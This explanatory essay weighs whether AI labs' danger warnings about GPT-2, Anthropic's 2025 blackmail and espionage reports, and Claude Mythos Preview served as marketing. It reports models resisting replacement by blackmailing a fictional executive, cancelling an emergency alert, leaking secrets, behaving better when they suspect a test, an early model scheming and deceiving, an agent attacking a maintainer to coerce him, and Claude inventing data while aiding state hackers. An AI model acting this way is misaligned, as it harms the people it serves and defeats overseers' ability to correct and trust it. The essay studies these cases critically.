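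OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. This argument is weak in a staged release, because each version makes the next look like a minor step. The full model's text was also noticeably more credible than text from the version released in May, and the contrast with having no public model would presumably have been starker.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had estimated in August that a detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate to be useful.

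When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but admitted that it could not know of every threat. Its longer report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), found people discussing misuse on public forums but no direct misuse, and attributed the discussion to media attention. If that is right, the warning also advertised GPT-2 to would-be abusers.

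The lack of misuse during those nine months is weak evidence that the full model was safe, since few people outside OpenAI had it. The years after November 2019 are a better test.

### The accusation of a publicity stunt

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that language researchers had reacted largely negatively. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to attract media attention. In a tweet reproduced by Packt Hub, the AI researcher Mark Riedl called the episode "a win-win-win for OpenAI", because the work was good, withholding it made it seem even better, and OpenAI could talk about saving the world. Matt Gardner, another researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model's results before any outside researcher Gardner knew of, and concluded that OpenAI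 had "intentionally" blown the story up.

Lowe explained the theory behind these complaints, which was that newspapers give more coverage to AI research that sounds dangerous, and a non-profit laboratory can expect more donations as it becomes better known. Lowe thought OpenAI was sincere, partly from knowing many of the people involved, but conceded that outsiders could not establish its motives. The advance briefings show that OpenAI wanted attention, but a laboratory that believed its own warning and wanted a public debate about publishing dangerous research would also have needed journalists.

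OpenAI argued that the field would eventually produce something dangerous and ought to practise first. In an interview reproduced by The Lowdown Blog (2019), Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, also pointed out that releasing the full model would be "irreversible". A laboratory that withholds a model can still publish it a few months later if it proves harmless. When such a delay does little damage, even a small chance of serious harm can justify it.

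OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model kept outside researchers from checking its results and may have encouraged people to replicate it. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, later suspected that fewer people would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply released it, because fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model.

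But some of those who could have undermined the experiment joined it. Connor Leahy, a student who trained a model of the same size, decided not to release it. He explained in *Addendum* that releasing it would "undermine my overall message", even though it turned out to be weaker than the original. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI also held back their larger models. So a voluntary norm had some influence for a few months.

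### What OpenAI's leaders said later

Five years after the announcement, Clark, who had since co-founded Anthropic, revisited the 2019 list of misuses in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). Clark wrote that all of them had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later, and that they had so far mattered less than OpenAI expected. The most disruptive use of language models, in Clark's view, was probably one OpenAI had missed, the mass production of low-grade web pages to make money. Clark also regretted that OpenAI had not run experiments to support each of its fears. It had tested synthetic news articles against real ones, for example, but had done nothing comparable for impersonation.

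Clark had become more wary of regulation as a result, and questioned proposals to require a licence for developing AI. Clark's examples included the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which appears to have discouraged reactor construction, although the cancellations before Three Mile Island suggest that this effect is easy to exaggerate.

In March 2025, OpenAI judged its former caution more harshly, describing GPT-2 in *How we think about safety and alignment* as a case of "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. It attributed this caution to an old belief that AI would reach human-level ability in one sudden jump, so the only way to prepare was to practise on weak systems.

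Brundage, who had left the company by then, disputed this history. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that he denied anybody had based the decision on a sudden jump and called the release "100% consistent" with OpenAI's later practice of deploying models gradually and learning from each one.

The February 2019 announcement mostly supports Brundage. It discusses fake news and spam, and predicts that performance will improve with more data and computing power, which is a forecast of gradual progress. Brundage's account is somewhat oversimplified, because the announcement contained no plan for further releases. MIT Technology Review described the staged release as a revision of OpenAI's position.

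Brundage was more worried about the future. In the new account, OpenAI seemed to treat concerns as alarmist and to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone could act, which Brundage called "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". By 2025 OpenAI had products to sell, and it was convenient for the company to describe its earlier caution as a mistake.

### Microsoft's billion dollars

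Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI in July 2019, five months after OpenAI said it would hold back GPT-2. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, later linked the two, writing that the refusal to release the model looked like marketing and adding, "I guess it worked!"

The companies gave other reasons. OpenAI needed a lot of money for computing power and preferred to license its technology to Microsoft rather than build its own product. Microsoft would become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and the two would develop new supercomputing technology together.

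In a June 2019 internal email, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, warned Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that the company was years behind its competitors in training large models. Scott had begun to take laboratories such as OpenAI more seriously after they built language models that Microsoft could not easily replicate. The email became public in an antitrust case against Google.

That is a response to capability, and GPT-2 may well have contributed to it. It could have done so even if OpenAI had published everything in February without mentioning danger. The extra publicity may have helped, but the order of events does not prove that the alarm brought the money. Scott's reasoning points to the simpler explanation that capability did.

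### A debate about norms, and no binding rule

OpenAI testified to Congress about synthetic media in June 2019, but no binding rule on releasing language models followed. This is not very surprising, because nobody could point to a victim and OpenAI had asked governments mainly for monitoring, which would have produced better statistics but no limits on release.

The debate continued among researchers instead. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit of companies and civil-society groups, started a project on responsible publication. One dispute was over the comparison with computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw often tells the manufacturer privately, waits for a repair and then publishes. OpenAI had borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" from this practice. EFF, a digital-rights group, objected that no manufacturer can repair society's vulnerability to fake news, so the public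 needed the information to defend itself. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) also found the comparison misleading but drew a nearly opposite lesson, that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security, because there is less to gain from publishing a danger when doing so does not lead to a repair.

Staged release continued as a voluntary practice. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended it, but describes how easily it can fail. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but they leaked 12 days later.

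### How GPT-2 became a reason to doubt later warnings

In April 2026, the month Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, the forum user surprisetalk (2026) reposted a 2019 *Slate* article about GPT-2 being too dangerous to release. One reply asked for a compilation of "all these classic OpenAI moments". GPT-2 suits such a compilation because almost anyone can now see how limited it was. The headline is also easier to remember than OpenAI's announcement, so people judge the company by a confident claim it did not make.

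Even so, Clark admits that the misuse came later and was less significant than OpenAI expected. OpenAI's caution also did little to prevent harm, since the full model was freely available from November 2019 and most of the misuse came only with better systems.

A single false alarm is weak evidence of bad judgement. Suppose a company withholds every model it thinks has a one-in-ten chance of causing serious harm. If its estimates are right, about nine out of ten will turn out to be harmless, and withholding each of those will look like a mistake. Thirty harmless models in a row would be much stronger evidence, because that would happen only about 4% of the time if the estimates were right. OpenAI never gave a probability for GPT-2, so it is hard to say how badly it misjudged the risk.

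Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, worries that people will remember only that OpenAI "looked silly". In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he argues that they need to understand exactly why holding back GPT-2 was a mistake. If OpenAI was wrong because it expected a weak model to cause harm that only a stronger one could cause, that is no reason to think the stronger one is safe.

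The episode gives people a reason to be sceptical of some forecasters. Dario Amodei and Clark co-wrote the 2019 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, so it is fair to count GPT-2 against their predictions of when a harm will arrive and how bad it will be. The episode is much less relevant to a claim that a particular model can already do something dangerous, because other people can test that claim directly.

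## Anthropic's 2025 reports on blackmail and AI-run spying

OpenAI had warned about what people might do with GPT-2, a text generator. In 2025 Anthropic published two alarming accounts of things its model, Claude, had already done. The first described a test, staged by Anthropic, in which Claude blackmailed a fictional engineer. The second described a real attack, in which hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to break into companies and government agencies.

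### The blackmail tests of May and June 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, with a system card, a document describing how a developer tested a new model. In one group of tests, Anthropic asked Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

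Claude often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. It did this more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values. But even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared Claude's values, Claude blackmailed the engineer in 84% of runs.

Anthropic explained in the same passage that Claude strongly preferred ethical ways of staying in service, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so the testers designed a scenario that left it only blackmail or accepting its replacement. The company concluded that this and other troubling behaviour did not amount to a major new risk.

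The system card also contained an arguably more worrying finding. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that an early version of the model schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic attributed this mostly to the early version's excessive obedience to harmful instructions, which it later reduced. Anthropic had no results from Apollo for the finished model.

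In June, Anthropic extended the blackmail test to 16 models from several developers. The new scenario gave each model the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The model then learned from company emails that the firm was taking a more global outlook, that an updated model would replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* notes that the emails also ruled out milder responses, for instance by saying that other decision-makers were unavailable.

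Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic's main chart showed these five models, and some of the other eleven blackmailed the executive far less often.

The researchers also varied the scenario to look for causes, and found that either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's was enough to produce harmful behaviour. In a more extreme version, the executive was in mortal danger and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Most of the models would do so, though Anthropic itself called the set-up "extremely contrived".

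### What the blackmail rates say about ordinary use

A rate of 96% describes what a model does once it is in the scenario. The danger in ordinary use also depends on how often similar situations occur, which the study did not measure. In a June 2025 passage that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it knew of no real cases. Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, attributed this to the narrow permissions of AI agents (models that can take actions as well as write text). Many could read emails but not send them, or needed a person's approval first.

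If that is the reason, the absence of real cases is weak evidence of what will happen when companies give agents more freedom. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites a real attempt at coercion. After a maintainer of a popular software library rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The incident makes the general worry harder to dismiss as fiction, though it doesn't show that blackmail is common. The researchers also urged caution about their newer tests, because they had deliberately searched for interesting failures and tailored many details to particular models.

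### The objection that Anthropic built the scenario to produce blackmail

Anthropic did build the scenario that way. In an account that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch described trying hundreds of prompts and adding details until Claude resorted to blackmail. The added details were that the chief executive was unreachable, colleagues had already failed to change the decision, and the deadline was close. The dispute is over how much such a result shows.

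*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers assumed they would recognise language when they saw it. It argues that many studies of scheming use elaborate fictional scenarios that seem to encourage unethical behaviour, then report that behaviour as evidence of scheming. On this view, researchers may be reading a motive into text that they all but requested in their prompts.

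Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, called the approach "deeply, offensively unserious work" and objected that Anthropic had not explained what real situation the scenario was meant to represent. Nostalgebraist then rewrote the scenario to resemble an ordinary business decision to change AI suppliers. Only one of 30 runs ended in blackmail, but Claude accepted the change without resistance in only about half. In others, it leaked the affair or invented technical objections. Nostalgebraist found this more alarming than Anthropic's result.

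Part of the explanation may be a single instruction that told the model to think about what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Results changed a great deal when Nostalgebraist altered that line. Lynch replied that blackmail persisted in Anthropic's scenario without the instruction.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended the study as an existence proof, a demonstration that a failure can happen. He argued that Anthropic trains Claude not to blackmail people and nobody in the scenario told it to, so it should not have done so even if the story was implausible or Claude was merely continuing it in the most natural way. Anthropic wants to know why the training failed.

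This is a good answer to the charge that the test was worthless, but it does not justify the headline percentages. A single run is enough to show that the behaviour can occur. The difference between 79% and 96% matters only for comparing models, but Anthropic had tuned the prompts on one of its own. The more informative finding is that the same prompts also produced the behaviour in rival models, so it was probably not a quirk of Claude's training.

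When the researchers asked Claude to state whether the scenario was real, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded the scenario was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad sign for safety testing, because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. But this is only a correlation, and a model playing a threatened AI might write that the threat is real as part of the performance.

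Anthropic's later research largely supported the critics' account of the mechanism. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude had treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and fallen back on what it had learned about AI characters before its safety training, probably from science fiction. In a related test, misbehaviour was much more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. But the researchers also traced the failure to a real gap in Claude's safety training. Nearly all of it had consisted of chat, with no practice in using tools to carry out tasks, just as companies were beginning to sell models for that work.

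They then tried to fix it in Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding explanations of the ethical reasons brought it down to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail on the test.

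That record looks better than it is. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, which can stop the tested behavior without fixing its cause. It did not do this with later models, but their training data may have included discussion of the famous test, as Hacker News commenter TyrunDemeg101 pointed out, citing one of Anthropic's footnotes.

Hubinger defended the study as research, but a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with "results that are visceral enough to land with people". The remark, which Willison (2026) reposted, is one employee's account of a project that involved many people. It counts against the theory that the test was an advertisement for customers, since the intended audience was officials. It also shows that Anthropic's critics were right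 to suspect that somebody wanted a shocking result. The demonstration was honest, because Anthropic disclosed how it had built the scenario, but a headline about a "96% blackmail rate" has no room to explain that the scenario closed off the model's other options.

### The espionage report of November 2025

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic announced an attack on real organisations rather than an invented company. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious use of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which the company noticed in mid-September. Anthropic attributed the activity with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful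 of successful break-ins. The company investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and informed the authorities and affected organisations.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. The company believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention.

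Anthropic also admitted that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. For example, it reported login details that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The company could see only how people used Claude, so it was inferring when it said that other leading models were probably open to the same abuse.

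A day later, Anthropic corrected its public summary, in which it had written that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. It changed this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The mistake exaggerated the speed perhaps a thousandfold and made Claude look more formidable.

The estimate of 80–90% seems to describe the work done after people had built the software framework that directed Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop for *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building this framework was the hardest part of the entire system. The attack also depended on people once it was under way, because Claude had to wait for a person to review its results before moving to the next stage. Klein still thought Claude saved a lot of labour, since the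 operation would otherwise have needed a team of about ten.

News outlets added their own exaggerations. CyberScoop, in an otherwise careful article, wrote that Anthropic had described breaches of at least 30 organisations, but the company had reported 30 targets and only a few successes.

### Security researchers' doubts

Many security researchers thought the evidence was too thin. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which reports of this kind normally include. These are technical traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the techniques were all off the shelf and that the report contained no actionable intelligence. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a consultant's verdict of "90% Flex 10%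 Value". Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported similar doubts.

Klein answered that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This may have protected those organisations, but the public could not check Anthropic's account. Other organisations have published more. A month earlier, for example, the security firm Volexity had included the usual technical evidence in a report on suspected Chinese hackers who used language models.

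Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for coming forward but pointed out that nobody outside the company could tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done. This is the report's main weakness as evidence of Claude's abilities, though it casts much less doubt on the claim that an attack took place. Anthropic also had a poor record on claims about Claude's abilities. The Stack recalls that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief had to back away from a boast about an earlier Claude model, which had apparently made up both a software flaw and its fix.

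It is unclear why Chinese state hackers would use an American product whose maker was watching for them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suspected that they wanted Anthropic to catch them and publicise the operation, to show Washington what they could do. If so, the hackers were using Anthropic's warning to advertise their own capabilities. Saade offered no direct evidence, and there are simpler explanations, such as Claude being better at the job than the alternatives.

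### The argument that the attack made Claude necessary for defence

Near the end of the report, Anthropic asks why anyone should keep developing and releasing models that people can misuse in this way. It answers that defenders need the same abilities the hackers exploited, so Claude is crucial to them too. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the case. The report recommends that security teams experiment with AI for detecting threats, finding weaknesses and responding to incidents.

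The danger thus becomes a reason to buy, which is an example of protective demand. The recommendation does not name Claude, though, and Anthropic also asks developers to strengthen safeguards and share more information about threats. The reasoning is plausible, because a defender who finds a weakness first can repair it. But the only defensive use the report describes is Anthropic's own investigation after the attacks, and the report does not compare how much Claude helped the attackers with how much it helps defenders. If attackers gain more than defenders, releasing a better model makes the average organisation less safe even if every organisation buys it.

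The account also fits the threat framing that Boin and colleagues described. In it, the cause was a foreign government, the system for catching abuse had worked, and the remedy was more of what Anthropic was already doing. A critic might instead have asked why the safeguards hadn't stopped the hackers sooner.

### What followed in Congress and the states

The espionage report fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than the blackmail test did, because the attack had real victims. But the public didn't know who they were, and Anthropic chose when to publish the report, two months after it first noticed the attack. No binding rule can be clearly traced to either report.

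California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. Its sponsor introduced it in January 2025, before the blackmail test, and the governor, who had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, signed it on September 29, six weeks before the espionage report. The law would not have covered much of what Anthropic disclosed. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their control and materially raises catastrophic risk, unless the behaviour occurs in a test designed to elicit it. The espionage would probably have fallen below the threshold for catastrophic harm, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

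New York legislators had been working on a similar bill, the RAISE Act, since March 2025. They passed it in June, between Anthropic's first blackmail result and the study of 16 models. The governor signed it in December, after the espionage report.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Anthropic had recently published its blackmail test, but 40 state attorneys general had objected to the ban before then. The espionage report had a more visible effect. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded with an urgent call for regulation, and two House subcommittees heard testimony from Anthropic in December. That same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. No binding federal rule for AI developers had followed by the spring of 2026.

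Opponents accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own advantage. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that shape rules to benefit themselves. LeCun thought the target was open models, which anyone can download and which Meta distributed. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar charge a month before the espionage report. He blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Jack Clark called the attack perplexing, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also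 rejected the accusation and that the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company.

This is nearly the reverse of the complaint that alarming talk keeps regulators away. A company could in principle use fear both to promote rules it finds acceptable and to prevent others. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so Sacks was right that it wanted state regulation, but the endorsement does not show that Anthropic was insincere about the dangers or that the law was designed to hurt its rivals.

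### Anthropic's funding and revenue

Anthropic was a $60 billion startup when the blackmail test came out (Goldman, 2025, *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*) and was worth $350 billion by early 2026 (Lewis-Kraus, *What Is Claude?*). Someone who wants to show that raising alarm is profitable could cite only these two figures.

The dates in between make the case much weaker. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $3 billion by the end of May, too soon for the blackmail test to have had much effect. It passed $5 billion in August. In September investors valued the company at $183 billion, two months before the espionage report came out. Microsoft and Nvidia announced investments of up to $15 billion on November 18, five days after that report, but companies do not normally negotiate a deal of that size so quickly.

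Demand from programmers is a better explanation for the growth. Lewis-Kraus writes that Anthropic dominates sales to businesses and that its coding assistant had recently gone viral. The hackers used that same assistant, Claude Code, so the espionage report may have impressed a few buyers who had not yet tried it. But no buyer appears to have said so publicly, and most of the growth came before the report.

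The blackmail test would have been a strange advertisement in any case. It suggested that Claude could form and carry out a plan, but a company deciding whether to let an AI system read its email is unlikely to find blackmail reassuring. The June study reduced the commercial damage by showing that Google's model resorted to blackmail just as often, so customers had little reason to switch.

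## Claude Mythos Preview: withheld from the public, offered to partners

The models in the blackmail and espionage reports were already available to the public, but in April 2026 Anthropic announced one, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too good at breaking into computers for general release. It offered the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Critics quickly called the announcement marketing. This case has more evidence than the earlier ones, because outsiders tested some of Anthropic's claims and share prices show how investors reacted for the security companies that stood to gain or lose.

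### The leak of March 26

Anthropic didn't choose when news of the model came out. On March 26, *Fortune* revealed that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store, including a draft announcement of the new model. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic described Mythos in the draft as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned that similar models would soon exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic blamed human error in configuring its publishing software and confirmed that it was testing its most capable model yet.

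I doubt the leak was a stunt, since a company warning about cybersecurity gains little by failing to secure its own files. The leaked draft is evidence of what Anthropic planned to say before anyone had criticised it. In the draft, Anthropic already paired the warning with a plan to give defenders early access. It also gave a commercial reason for caution, that the model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release.

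The same files described a retreat for the heads of large European companies at an English country manor, where guests would try unreleased Claude capabilities. Nolan presents this as part of Anthropic's drive to win corporate customers. Those capabilities may not have included Mythos, but Anthropic evidently thought that previewing unreleased technology helped sales.

### What Anthropic announced on April 7

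Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave three examples, all of which developers had already repaired. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into an exploit (a working method of attack) that gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

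A longer technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), describes the method. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and essentially asked the model to find a security flaw. They ran many copies of the model at once, each starting from a different file, and used another copy to filter out unimportant reports. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

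The researchers also compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, on Firefox flaws that had since been fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. This difference mattered more to Anthropic than the number of flaws found. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the ability to build complete attacks as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

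Instead of launching Claude Mythos Preview publicly, Anthropic gave partners access through Project Glasswing. The eleven outside partners were Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

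Glasswing offered partners a free trial followed by set prices, which is an ordinary way to sell software. It also put the model where it could do the most good, because fixing a flaw in Linux or a major browser protects its users, including those who have never heard of Anthropic.

Carlini and colleagues advised organisations outside the programme to look for flaws with models already on sale, including Opus 4.6 and its competitors, and to install security updates faster. So in warning about a model the public couldn't buy, they also recommended one Anthropic was already selling. This is protective demand, as in the espionage report, although installing updates faster requires no AI.

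### Whether anyone could check the claims

Heidy Khlaaf, who formerly worked on safety at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the announcement "a marketing post". In remarks quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Khlaaf said Anthropic had given no false-positive rate (the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real) and no comparison with existing automated tools. Khlaaf also said that withholding the model prevented independent experts from checking the claims, while Anthropic presented the decision as a public service. Henry Ajder, who advises companies on AI, disagreed in the same article and thought the claims substantial.

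Khlaaf was right that the headline number depended on Anthropic's word. Over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that withholding them made some claims hard to verify. For some flaws they published a hash, a short code computed from a document, so that anyone could later confirm that Anthropic had the document in April. They acknowledged that a hash proves nothing about what the document contains.

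Anthropic's best evidence for the number came from outside contractors, who checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic inferred that the model had probably found over a thousand more critical flaws. The inference is shaky, because the company sent its most severe findings for human review and these may not resemble the rest. The 89% also measures agreement about severity, not the rate of false positives. The researchers reported no false positives so far on FFmpeg, where they used a tool that reliably confirms memory errors. This answers part of Khlaaf's objection for that kind of flaw.

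flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* found another oddity. Anthropic's 244-page system card contains no count of newly discovered flaws, and the "thousands" appear only in the blog post and the Glasswing announcement. This doesn't make the number false, but it is strange to leave the most striking claim out of the most formal document.

The best independent test came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level challenges, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model had solved any challenges at that level before April 2025.

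AISI also built a simulated company network and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take it over. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The attack was made easier because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against strong defences. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, built around industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the sections that involved ordinary office computing.

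These results are far from the most alarming press coverage. The columnist Thomas Friedman had warned in *The New York Times* that if such a tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist group would be able to hack any major infrastructure system. A false story that Mythos had hacked the National Security Agency also spread online. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI* traces it to a senator's remark about an exercise in which the agency had used Mythos to probe its own classified networks. The true version is still a considerable endorsement. (A US directive later blocked access for foreign nationals, AISI among them, which made outside checking harder.)

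Results on real software accumulated over the following months. Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) that its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and it invited about 150 more organisations to join. Tenable, a security company outside the original list of named partners, spent 30 days running frontier models on its own code. Its *30 days with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the work produced reproducible exploits as well as bug reports. A reproducible exploit makes a false positive unlikely, because other people can run the attack and see whether it works. Tenable sells security products and wanted readers to conclude that they needed to act, but it also had reason to be wary of a model that might replace some of those products.

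The claim that Mythos Preview could find serious flaws and build exploits without human help held up well. The claim of thousands of flaws now looks plausible too, given what the partners found. The idea that any determined criminal could use the model to bring down a well-defended network came mainly from commentators and never had much support.

### How large the advance was

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, accepted that the model was better but thought people had overreacted. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he objected that the Firefox test had left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that stops a successful attack from spreading to the rest of the computer. Carlini and colleagues had disclosed this in a footnote. Marcus also argued that freely downloadable models could already do a fair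 amount of the same work, and that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote. Even so, he took the demonstration as proof that the country needed to get its regulation in order.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport points out that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding over 500 previously unknown flaws, some of them decades old. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a standard cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which Newport considers solid incremental progress. He concludes that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until somebody independent has checked them.

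The improvement on the same benchmarks can look larger when measured by failures, since the new model failed about half as often as the old one. A small improvement at each step also matters a great deal in an attack that needs every step to work. In AISI's simulation, Mythos Preview got only six steps further than Opus 4.6 on average, but it was the only model that ever reached the end. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.6 produced two exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181, a gain that is much harder to describe as incremental, even though the test left out the sandbox for both models.

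Marcus and Newport both relied on experiments by AISLE, a company that sells AI-assisted bug hunting. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, gave small, cheap models the code containing the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models he tried detected one of these flaws, in the operating system FreeBSD. But AISLE had given each model the faulty section of code, often with a hint about what to look for. In a passage that a reader quoted beneath Newport's essay, AISLE itself described the results as an upper bound on what the small models would achieve if they had to search a whole program.

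The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* treats AISLE's work and a second replication effort as evidence against Mythos Preview's exclusivity, not its overall performance. The essay *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* distinguishes finding a vulnerability, which is like noticing a weakness in a padlock's design, from building an exploit, which is like making the tool that opens it. AISLE's test concerned finding vulnerabilities, while Anthropic was more worried about building exploits.

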